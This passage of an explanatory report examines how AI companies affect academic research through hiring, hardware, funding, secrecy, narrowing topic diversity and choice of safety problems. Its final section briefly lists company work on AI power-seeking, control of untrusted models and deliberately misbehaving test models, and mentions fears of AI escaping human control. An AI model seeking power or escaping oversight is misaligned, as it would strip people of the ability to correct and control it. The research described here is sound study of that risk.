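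AI companies never release some of their models. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar (2026) point out that staff at leading laboratories use models months ahead of anything the public can buy. For the median researcher at OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Outside economists studying how such systems change skilled work have to rely largely on what OpenAI reports.

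Competition among AI companies probably helps outside researchers. Companies that trail the leaders have a reason to publish their models' weights, because free models attract users, while the companies with the strongest models keep their weights private. If the market shrank to two or three leaders, universities might have fewer models whose weights they could study.

### Chips and software made for someone else

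Modern AI chips are extremely fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, because *deep neural networks*, the layered models behind today's chatbots, spend most of their time doing this. The chips are much worse at other kinds of calculation. A contributor to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, describes an idea that strays from this pattern as "at best a high-risk long shot". The computer scientist Sara Hooker, one of the critics of Chatbot Arena, coined the term *hardware lottery* for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

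If a new method needs a fifth as many calculations as a neural network, but the chip does each one 20 times more slowly, the method will take four times as long to run. A company that believed in it could pay engineers to write special code, or even commission a chip. A doctoral student would have to publish the slow result, so most will choose another topic before they start.

The main ideas behind neural networks were in place by the 1980s, but the method looked unpromising for years, until researchers found that graphics chips made for video games suited it very well. Some other method may be in the same position today, and it would be hard to know, because showing its promise would require hardware that nobody has built.

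The pursuit of profit mostly explains this. Designing a chip costs so much that any manufacturer will aim at the largest group of customers, and ten competing chip companies would all have noticed the demand for neural networks. Concentration could still make the problem somewhat worse, because one of ten firms might profit from serving unusual customers, while a manufacturer as dominant as Nvidia has little reason to serve them.

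Free software works in a similar way, but its benefits are easier to see. Before Meta released PyTorch, a student might have spent months writing code that now takes an afternoon. PyTorch saves the most time on the methods Meta's engineers had in mind, though volunteers have since extended it to many others.

### Hiring the students and their teachers

Companies hire valuable researchers away from universities. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking their publications to US Census records of their employers and pay. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% by 2019, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*.

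Pay for the best-paid researchers has risen much faster in companies than in universities. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the study's figures for the top 1%. Their annual income rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in companies and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as older ones, and about 70% of those who left were still in a company five years later. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) mentions a more recent reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

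Firms pay these salaries because they compete with each other. An employer without rivals could pay much less, so concentration is probably not what draws professors out of universities. Research resources can also attract them. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, wanted the data, compute and budget needed for safety research on the most advanced models.

Companies can influence students' choice of research topics before hiring them. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used data on 150,000 computer science researchers to compare people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Students who want such a job therefore have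 a reason, beyond the usual academic ones, to choose topics that leading AI conferences are likely to accept.

Miserocchi and colleagues also estimate that researchers publish less after they join a top firm, resulting in about 1,000 fewer AI papers a year and 2,000 fewer in the rest of computer science. The larger loss is outside AI, in fields that gain little from the hiring. These people may be doing excellent work inside the companies, but researchers elsewhere can't read it. Akcigit and colleagues likewise found that researchers who move publish less and patent more.

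The evidence on the quality of the remaining published work is mixed. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, a 2026 literature review, describes a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 researchers, which found that those who moved to industry produced less cited and less novel work over time. But *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a study in which papers by industry teams were more likely to be highly cited and to change the direction of later work. Both findings can be true if companies hire the strongest researchers, because their teams would then do better than the average university group even if each person did somewhat less original work than before.

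#### What happens to the students left behind

A departing professor also stops teaching. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, identified 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded companies. They then used data on 504 graduates who had started AI firms to examine whether universities that lost more professors produced fewer such founders.

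They did, if the professors had tenure and left four to six years before the students graduated. A typical difference between universities in the number of such departures (one standard deviation) went with nearly 5% fewer founders, and with 20% less early funding for their firms, or about $1.66 million. Departures in the last three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin considered several explanations:

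- The best students might have gone elsewhere. But universities that lost professors attracted as many winners of prestigious AI fellowships to their PhD programmes as before.
- The professors might have taken their students with them. But they knew the students of their last few years best, and it was later arrivals who founded fewer firms.
- The local economy might have turned down. But 87% of the founders set up in a different city from their university, and the number of other technology start-ups didn't fall.

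The best-fitting explanation is that students who arrived after a professor left never learned what that professor would have taught them. This isn't certain, because departures weren't randomly assigned and 504 founders across 84 universities is not a large sample. The study also measures start-ups, which are only loosely connected to research topics. But it is directly relevant to concentration, because a company that hires a professor may also prevent a few future competitors, even if nobody intends it.

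#### Leave, joint posts and joint papers

Many professors who join companies keep their university posts, either by taking leave or through a *dual appointment*, in which they work part of the week for the company. Universities can benefit if these professors return with experience they could not have gained on campus. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes that ideal but expects most colleagues now on leave at AI laboratories to stay there, according to 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese news report that draws on *The Information*. The professors it names include Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, who joined Meta in July 2026 and had co-authored the study that exposed Meta's 27 private versions. The move is not improper, but few people can carry out such an audit, and companies are competing to hire them.

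The hiring now extends to people who study AI's effects on society. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic recruited three leading economists of AI and jobs between May and July 2026. Their research will go to decision-makers in government and business, and some observers worry that corporate backing could distort it. In *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026), Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, discusses losing faculty. Hiring can also move people toward neglected work, as when the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics.

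Academics who stay at universities may still write papers with company colleagues. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared the papers and published code of university, company and mixed teams in four areas of AI. Purely academic work still made up most of the literature and differed clearly from work with company authors. Mixed teams leaned toward the companies' questions and habits, and did better with both their papers and their code. If companies' priorities spread mainly through direct collaboration, many university researchers remain fairly independent of them. But companies may also choose partners who already share their interests, in which case collaboration changes those partners' research less than it seems to.

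### How much research do companies pay for?

Companies also give universities grants, fellowships and free computing time. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) is based on a search for funders in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers that thanked a company was under 2% before 2015, reached 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies supported about half of the papers, five times as many as companies did.

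That is much less than the 38% of papers at leading conferences that had a company co-author in 2020. The two figures measure different things, as four imaginary papers show.

| Paper | Counted by authors' employers | Counted by acknowledged funding |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff write it without outside help | Yes | Usually not, since a salary isn't a grant |
| A professor with a part-time job at Meta writes it | Yes, if she lists both employers | Only if she thanks Meta for money |
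| A university team writes it with an Amazon grant | No | Yes |
| A university team uses free computing time from Microsoft and doesn't mention it | No | No |

The 9% figure is a minimum because it comes from counting acknowledgements. Companies spend most of their AI research money on their own staff, and acknowledgements miss nearly all of that spending. Some authors also forget or choose not to thank their funders. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that, as of early 2025, the main association for research on language and computing did not require its conference authors to declare conflicts of interest.

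Bosten and Kleinberg found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing published since 2000 had at least one company author, and that the share was more than a third in 2024. Just 2.68% of all the papers had only company authors, so companies took part mostly by writing papers with outside researchers. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study that used a broader measure, financial ties to a large technology company. It found that 59% of articles on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had an author with such ties. These ties may affect an author's loyalties, but they don't show that the company paid for the article.

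Acknowledged funding fell across the ten conferences after 2020, but the share of language research papers with company authors did not peak until 2022, so the fall doesn't mean that companies withdrew. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving away from conferences and releasing more work themselves, as Meta did with its report on LLaMA. They also mention cost-cutting after the pandemic.

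Company-funded papers are cited more. Their median is 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funding. Gnewuch and Ruas emphasise a starker comparison, in which 12% of company-funded papers are highly cited, against 4% of other funded papers. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) by the number of papers in the group. The h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method favours smaller groups, and the company-funded group is the smallest. The medians are a fairer comparison, but we can't tell from them whether the money made the papers better or companies chose projects that were already promising.

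Other differences were slight. Company-funded papers cited work that was 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for unfunded papers. Company-funded papers also cited each other a little more than expected, but papers with every other kind of funding did so to a greater degree.

Company grants could influence research without anyone falsifying results, because academics propose projects that sponsors are likely to want. The best evidence comes from other fields. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of nutrition research in which articles funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor as articles with no industry funding. No one has made an equivalent comparison for AI, and it would be harder to do, because a paper reporting a better image classifier doesn't favour a sponsor the way a paper reporting benefits of fruit juice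 does. In AI, funding is more likely to affect researchers' choice of topic than their conclusions.

### What companies keep to themselves

Secrecy affects all of these channels, and the researchers who study the harms of AI complain about it most. *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, presented by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in October 2026, surveyed the coalition's members, who don't take money from large technology companies. Of the independent AI researchers who answered, 72% called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work. They describe AI systems that make decisions in parts no outsider can inspect. Governments that use these systems often don't know that those parts are closed, so they can't properly check the systems for bias.

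The respondents belong to an organisation that campaigns on this issue, so the 72% can't represent AI researchers in general. Someone who designs new training methods, for example, may never need access to a company's system. But the members are the kind of researchers likely to find problems that companies overlook, and no one can audit a system for bias without access to it.

Companies still publish a great deal. According to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), the number of AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) written only by company researchers rose by about 105% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Preprints by mixed teams grew by 56% and then 48%. Researchers have been found to publish less after joining a company, but total output can still grow because companies have hired so many more of them. The growth is also consistent with secrecy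 about the leading models, since a company can publish hundreds of papers on smaller matters while withholding the training data and code of the product that earns its income.

Much of this secrecy is aimed at competitors, so a company with no close rival would lose less by being open. It would also risk losing fewer customers if it refused critics access. Independent auditors might therefore get no more access under a monopoly, even if other scientists learned more.

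The Coalition for Independent Technology Research says that large AI laboratories have served aggressive subpoenas on small non-profits, and 55% of the researchers it surveyed reported that their personal safety was getting worse. It also complains that funders with close ties to Silicon Valley prefer speculative long-term dangers to present harms such as biased decisions and disinformation. How to divide money between the two is disputed, and the coalition's members have an interest in the answer. They do not blame companies alone, since the US government has cut grants for this kind of research and some charities now hesitate to replace the money because they fear lawsuits from the Trump administration.

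## Has AI research narrowed, and did companies cause it?

If companies' datasets, software and job offers steer outside researchers toward the companies' own interests, AI papers should concentrate on fewer topics. To some extent they have. The range of topics stopped widening around 2017, and by 2025 language models were the largest single topic at the main conferences. It is much harder to show that companies caused this, because deep learning worked so well that researchers would probably have moved to it regardless of who funded them.

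### How to measure narrowing

*Thematic diversity* is how evenly a field's papers are spread over its topics. To measure it, researchers first sort papers into topics, often with software that groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. They then combine the topics' shares into one number. A common choice is *Shannon entropy*, written H:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the first topic's share of all papers, p₂ is the second's, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. H is zero when every paper is on the same topic and highest when all topics have equal shares. An entropy of 1.68 is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert H into the number of equally popular topics that would produce the same score, which is e (about 2.72) raised to the power H.

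Suppose a field has ten topics with 10% of the papers each. Each topic contributes 0.23, so H is 2.30, and e to the power 2.30 is 10. If one topic instead has 55% of the papers and the other nine have 5% each, the big topic contributes 0.33 and the others 0.15 each, so H is 1.68. The field is then only as diverse as one with about five equal topics.

Nobody has to abandon a topic for this to happen, as long as the field is growing.

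| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the most popular topic | 100 | 2,200 |
| Papers on each of the other nine topics | 100 | 200 |
| All papers | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of each of the other nine topics | 10% | 5% |
| Entropy | 2.30 | 1.68 |
| Equal topics that would give the same entropy | 10 | about 5 |

Researchers are writing twice as many papers on each of the nine smaller topics, but each topic's share of papers has halved. Whether that counts as neglect depends on what the topic needs. Someone trying to solve a problem may only care that research on it has doubled, but the share matters to someone competing for a professorship or a conference prize, because those don't increase as fast as papers do.

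The result also depends on how finely the software divides the papers. If it split the popular topic into eleven subtopics of 5% each, the field would have twenty equal topics and an entropy of 3.00. The same papers would then make the field look more diverse than it did at the start. This matters a lot for language models, because that label covers translation, medical advice, automated programming and much else.

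Software can also rate papers as similar because they share a writing style, even if their subjects differ. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much papers in several sciences differ from each other. Papers in health and the life sciences seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but much of that similarity came from stock phrases. Once the researchers removed 105 of these phrases, the trend looked much closer to the flat trends in physics and mathematics.

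### Diversity rose, then stalled

The founding study is *A narrowing of AI research?* by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), first released in 2020. They picked out roughly 100,000 AI papers from the 1.84 million posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a site for sharing work before peer review. Their software found 750 topics, and they dropped 193 that were mostly collections of generic academic words, leaving more than 550.

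They then measured diversity in three ways. Entropy and a similar index show how evenly the papers are spread across topics. The economist Martin Weitzman's measure depends only on how different the topics are from each other, so a field with 99% of its papers on one topic can still score well if the other 1% are on very unusual topics. The Rao-Stirling measure combines evenness and difference.

By the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and was flat from 2017. By Weitzman's measure, it rose and levelled off earlier. Deep learning therefore seems to have made AI research more varied for a few years, as people tried it on many kinds of problem. Over the 2010s, computer vision, language, security and the effects of AI on society each took up a larger share of research. Symbolic methods, which reason with explicit rules, lost share.

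Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a broader definition of AI, with different software for finding topics, and with a sample of 1,000 papers from each year. They found broadly the same pattern each time, and in some versions diversity had begun to fall. Up to 2020, AI research had mostly stopped broadening, so "narrowing" is a strong word for the change.

The evidence for the rise in diversity may also be weaker than the evidence for the stall. Researchers posted 94% of the AI papers in the collection after 2012, so the data for earlier years come from the few researchers who were already using the site. Some of the rise could come from new kinds of researchers starting to post there. Taking equal samples from each year corrects for the number of papers but not for who wrote them.

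*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI papers into 150 topics and uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers are spread across them. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then began to rise. By this measure, AI research was narrowing in the same years Klinger and colleagues found it broadening fastest. The two studies used different topic lists, and each could be right for the topics it used. They agree only that the field was no longer broadening by the late 2010s.

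### Company papers cover fewer topics

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one company author with the rest. A larger collection usually covers more topics, so they drew 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Company papers were less diverse by every measure.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues estimated how diverse AI research was between 2018 and 2020 at 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, allowing for how much each one published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 of the 18 versions of this calculation, but the difference was statistically significant in only five of those 15.

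Google, Microsoft, MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the organisations with the narrowest research. The estimates are too uncertain to rank individual organisations, but the four universities are also the ones that write the most papers with companies. They may have absorbed the companies' interests, or they may be the universities best able to keep up with the leading methods, which would make companies want to work with them.

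Houssard found the same difference in a separate set of papers that came with published code. In all four areas of AI he studied, university papers had higher entropy than company papers, again in equal-sized samples. He also checked how often papers combined topics that rarely appear together, a rough sign of originality. Papers with a company author did so less often.

Even so, companies write too few papers to narrow the field by themselves. They contributed to about 20% of AI papers in 2020. If a field had ten topics and companies wrote 20% of its papers, all on one topic, while everyone else spread their papers evenly over all ten, the field would still be as diverse as one with 8.8 equal topics. Real companies spread their papers far more widely than that. The timing doesn't fit well either. The 15 most active companies contributed to about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019,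 and their share then fell, so a surge of company papers isn't why diversity stalled.

To have caused much narrowing, companies must have changed what other people study. Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of this in citations. Papers with a company author had 26 citations on average, against 14 for the others. After they adjusted for a paper's topic, its age and the size of the collaboration, company papers still had about twice as many. This is consistent with companies having influence, but a researcher can cite Google's paper on translation without changing what she studies.

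### Language models take over

The data in the founding study end more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers later years as well, using keywords extracted from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences from 2017 to 2025. ACL focuses on language, CVPR on computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS on machine learning in general.

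Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. There were 944 in 2023, and by 2025 there were 3,720, about 19% of all papers at these conferences. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and video, rose from almost none before 2021 to 2,101 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban compare these jumps to phase transitions in physics, such as water freezing, because the topics stayed marginal for years and then surged within one to three years.

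The older topics mostly didn't shrink. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025. Excluding papers with "language model" among their keywords, the total still nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. At NeurIPS, the largest of the five, established subjects such as optimisation still had many papers but lost share, like the nine smaller topics in the earlier example. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, kept its share, at about 6% in both 2017 and 2025.

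ACL is the exception. The number of papers there on several traditional language problems, such as correcting grammar and working out which person a "she" refers to, stopped growing or fell. Machine translation peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022, although the conference is now about three times as large as in 2019. Papers on language models rose from 5 to 447 in three years.

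Some of this change is probably only a change of label. In 2019 a researcher who wanted better translations would have written a paper on "neural machine translation". In 2025 she might use a language model for the same problem and choose "large language models" as her keyword. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) found this pattern on a large scale in software engineering research. Papers on language models accounted for nearly all of that field's recent growth, but more than nine in ten addressed problems that researchers had already studied in the earlier years of deep learning. So the methods became much more alike while the range of problems hardly changed.

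Topic labels can also hide narrowing. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models, and Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that this explains why the number of reinforcement learning papers grew faster in 2024 and 2025. Counting reinforcement learning and language models as separate topics therefore makes the field look more varied than it is.

A narrower field isn't necessarily worse. As the OECD essay on the subject points out, concentrating on the best method may stop researchers from wasting time on dead ends. Klinger and colleagues add that some of the variety in university research may come from inertia, or from departments that lack the skills and equipment to use newer methods.

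One argument for variety is that nobody can tell in advance which methods are dead ends. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train today's neural networks, had few uses for decades, and it became the basis of the field only because some people had kept working on it. Klinger and colleagues also argue that one method won't suit every purpose. Deep learning, for example, needs a lot of data, which advertisers have and schools mostly don't. These are good reasons to keep some people working on unfashionable methods, but they don't establish how many, and Klinger and colleagues don't measure the value of diversity.

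### Would it have happened anyway?

The simplest explanation for the narrowing is that deep learning worked. Until about 2014, the best translation software relied on statistics about which words tend to go together. Academics then proposed neural networks that translated better and needed less hand-tuning, and both universities and companies switched.

*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* supports this account. It used software to extract the methods, tools, datasets and measures named in 17,783 language-processing papers from 2000 to 2022, and compared what academics and companies mentioned each year. The two sets grew more alike, fastest after 2018, when researchers everywhere began building on large models that were already trained. Throughout the period, more than half of the citations in company papers were to academic work. If universities had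 merely been following companies, we would expect the citations to run mostly the other way.

But a method's success depends partly on the companies, which supplied much of the hardware, software and data behind it. This makes it hard to tell whether researchers adopted a method because it worked or because of the companies' influence. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was both a commercial launch and the most convincing demonstration until then that language models worked. The number of papers on language models took off the following year, and the timing fits either explanation.

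*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* reports that computer science is converging on deep learning and generative AI, while the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics didn't change after 2022. Physicists and mathematicians use language models too, so the recent narrowing isn't a general effect of writing papers with AI, or of academic life since the pandemic. It happened in the field that studies AI. The comparison doesn't show whether researchers study AI because it works, because it is fashionable or because companies pay for it.

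Researchers can follow fashion without help from companies. By the end of the 1960s, computer scientists had largely abandoned neural networks in favour of symbolic methods. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) cites an estimate that the military paid for 75% of AI research in the United States between 1964 and 1974. When neural networks came back in the 1980s, before Google existed, a survey asked about 700 people why they had chosen to work on them. Those who joined during the boom were more likely than earlier researchers to mention recent successes, other people's good opinion, available funding and financial rewards, and less likely to say that the subject was intellectually compelling.

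Jobs are the other likely cause, because students have a reason to pick topics that appeal to employers. Companies can influence research this way even if none of them wants universities to change. Fifty medium-sized employers who all wanted people with experience of language models would have much the same effect as a few large ones. If this explanation is right, the narrowing comes mostly from companies' pursuit of profit, and concentration plays little part.

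Closer collaboration between universities and companies probably isn't the explanation. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* compares the share of AI papers with both academic and company authors to the share expected if authors teamed up at random. For example, if 80% of authors were academics and 20% worked for companies, about 67% of five-author papers would include both. The actual share stayed between about 15% and 25% from 2021 to 2025. That was roughly a quarter to a third of the share expected at random, or a third to a half after the researchers adjusted for papers whose authors' employers they couldn't identify.

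Random mixing is an odd standard, since people mostly write papers with nearby colleagues, and two departments of the same university would probably fall short of it too. The trend is more informative. The share of mixed papers hardly changed while language models came to dominate the field, so a rise in mixed papers can't have caused that shift. Existing partnerships could still have mattered, and this measure doesn't capture influence through jobs, software and free models.

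### What researchers told an interviewer in 2016

Sam Work, then a master's student at University College London, interviewed twelve machine learning researchers from universities and companies in Britain, Canada and the United States in the summer of 2016. Work asked interviewees to suggest other people to talk to, and warns that the group doesn't represent the field.

One interviewee who worked in a company said that very few academic projects had changed course because of companies' new interest in machine learning. This was the clearest denial in the interviews that companies had redirected academic research. Several people who had moved from a university to a company said that their own research was much the same as before. One felt less pressure on the direction of research in a company, because academics constantly have to produce the next paper and apply for the next grant.

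As an example of the opposite, one academic said reviewers had begun to reject papers for having no experiments on Atari video games, which Google's DeepMind had made famous as a test for AI systems. The academic thought this was a bad reason to reject a paper, and added that the reviewers might well have had no connection with DeepMind. Other people had started to treat a company's impressive work as the standard, which put researchers working on different problems at a disadvantage. Some interviewees thought that ignoring research fashions could damage a career.

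These accounts can all be true. The person who says few projects have changed is thinking of people who already had projects. Reviewers' expectations are more likely to affect a researcher's next project, or students who haven't chosen one yet. People are also bad at judging what influenced them. One company researcher said it was impossible to tell whether academics had copied an idea from a company's paper or had arrived at the same question on their own.

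Most of the twelve expected the companies' interest to fade, as it had after earlier booms, and expected many professors to return to universities. So far they have been wrong. Because the interviews come from a time when researchers thought company influence was temporary, they don't show how people feel about it now that a few companies build nearly all the leading models.

### How to separate cause from coincidence

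To find out whether companies narrowed AI research, we need to know what researchers would have studied without them. Klinger and colleagues suggest following researchers who move from a university to a company, or start working with one, to see whether their topics change.

If professors' research narrowed after they joined companies, that alone doesn't prove the move caused it, because everyone's topics were changing. Suppose 100 professors join companies, and their papers go from covering the equivalent of 20 equally common topics to 12. If similar professors who stayed in universities went from 20 to 15 over the same years, the general trend explains five of the eight lost topics and the move explains at most three. Even those three are uncertain, since companies most want to hire professors who were already turning to language models.

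A more convincing test would use some event that affects one group and not another for reasons unrelated to their topics. There are several candidates:

- Leading conferences accept some papers and reject others like them. Miserocchi and colleagues used this to study careers, and the same comparison could show whether the two groups' later topics differ.
- Professors leave for companies. Gofman and Jin used this to study start-ups, and the same method could show whether the students who arrive afterwards choose different topics.
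- Canada's national computing platform has to turn researchers away. If it gave out some of its time by lottery, winners and losers would differ only by luck.

If the lottery's winners all turned to large language models, it would suggest that many academics study other things only because they can't afford to do what companies do. Part of the diversity that Klinger and colleagues found in universities would then come from a lack of money, and giving universities more computing power could narrow the field further.

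The studies of careers and start-ups show that the first two designs are workable, but neither measured whether research topics became more alike. Klinger and colleagues call their work descriptive, and Khanbayov and Kurban say theirs does not examine causes.

The effect of concentration would need a separate test. The comparisons above are all between companies and universities, so they could show at most that working for or with a company narrows people's research, not that three large companies narrow it more than thirty small ones would. In theory, concentration might even broaden research, because a single employer has no reason to have two teams race to solve the same problem. One test would be to compare how the range of topics changes at AI laboratories that merge and at those that stay separate. But it would have to rely on published work, and the largest companies now leave much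 of their most important work unpublished.

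## Which problems do the leading companies study, and which do they leave?

The leading AI companies publish a lot of research on testing their models before release and much less on what happens to people afterwards. Before release, a company that makes a chatbot can test whether it will tell people how to make a poison. Once millions of people are using it, the company can also find out whether it gives bad advice about chest pains, or whether lonely teenagers talk to it all night. Commercial motives explain part of this imbalance, but university researchers neglect many of the same problems.

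### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other material. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and the model put each of these into one of eight categories.

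Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. Counted this way, the universities wrote 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. The company papers averaged 78 citations each, and the university papers 22.

About one in six company papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with one in eight university papers. But the companies' safety papers cluster in testing and *alignment* (training a model to behave as people intend), which both happen mostly before release. Universities now produce almost all the work on ethics and bias, such as studies of whether a model treats job applicants differently by race.

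Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words connected with harm in everyday use. They found 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output) and 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output). The last two columns of the table adjust for the universities' larger output.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
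|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies gave much less attention than universities to medicine, misinformation and finance. They gave about the same attention to persuasion, advertising, audits and copyright, and twice as much to accuracy. None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

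### Is the reason commercial?

Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives influence which problems AI companies study. A company has complete records of how its products behave, but it also has the most to lose from publishing them. Families have sued Character.AI, whose chatbots act as companions, alleging that they encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A company that published a careful study of this danger in its own product would give evidence to the people suing it.

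They also blame the belief, which has shaped several leading laboratories, that the worst danger is a future AI system escaping human control. People who believe this tend to study the model itself and pay less attention to the product built around it. This belief could lead a non-profit laboratory to the same choices, since it isn't a commercial motive.

Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain everything in the table. Invented facts are a legal risk too, since lawyers have got into trouble for relying on cases that a chatbot made up, yet companies study accuracy more than universities do. Researchers at Anthropic have even published evidence that people sometimes prefer well-written flattery to a correct answer, an awkward finding for a company that trains its models on people's preferences.

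A better commercial explanation is that companies study the faults their customers notice. A law firm that gets an invented case may cancel its subscription. But when a stranger uses a chatbot to write a fake news story, the people who believe it are harmed without being customers, so the company has less reason to study the problem. This incentive comes from the pursuit of profit and would exist with fifty AI companies as well as with five.

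The gaps in medicine and finance are weaker evidence. Stanford and New York University have medical schools and business schools, whose staff write about hospitals and banks. The search for medical papers looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety. The difference between companies and universities may therefore have more to do with which institutions have hospitals than with whether companies are hiding something. Still, the search found only about 16 papers on medical safety from eleven of the world's most active AI institutions in more than five years.

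### Which safety research pays

An earlier review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked more closely at the work companies do before release. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They took 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by type of research. For each type, they asked whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

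| Type of research | Papers | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training models on human feedback | 31 | More helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Insights for building better models, and an attraction for recruits |
| Robustness (behaving well in unfamiliar situations) | 10 | Products that customers can trust with riskier tasks |
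| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | Evidence for regulators, and some say over how the tests work |
| Reducing a model's tendency to seek power | 3 | Little, and the product may become less useful |
| Honesty, designs that are safe from the start, removing dangerous knowledge, deliberately misbehaving models | 8 | Varies |
| Dangers from several AI systems interacting, and keeping control of a model nobody trusts | 0 | Varies |

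Training on human feedback serves both safety and profit. People rate a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Researchers developed the method for safety, and it also made chatbots far more pleasant to use. Research on power-seeking, by contrast, conflicts with profit. A company that sells a system for running a supply chain wants it to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently, and safety researchers would like to limit those tendencies.

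Delaney and colleagues expected three types of research to progress slowly without outside funding: designing systems to be safe from the start, studying how several AI systems interact, and deliberately building models that misbehave to test whether safety methods can fix them. The last forecast now looks wrong, because Anthropic has since published several studies of such models. Some are on a separate website, so a count based only on its main research page would leave them out.

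The values of a company's staff may partly explain which problems it studies, but Delaney and colleagues left them out of their analysis. The founders of all three companies said that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect the company's own history more than any general incentive.

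When three companies do most of the work, one company can account for most of a line of research, and that research would shrink quickly if the company lost interest. With thirty companies of similar size, no single one would matter as much, but perhaps none could pay for as large an interpretability team.

### Do universities fill the gaps?

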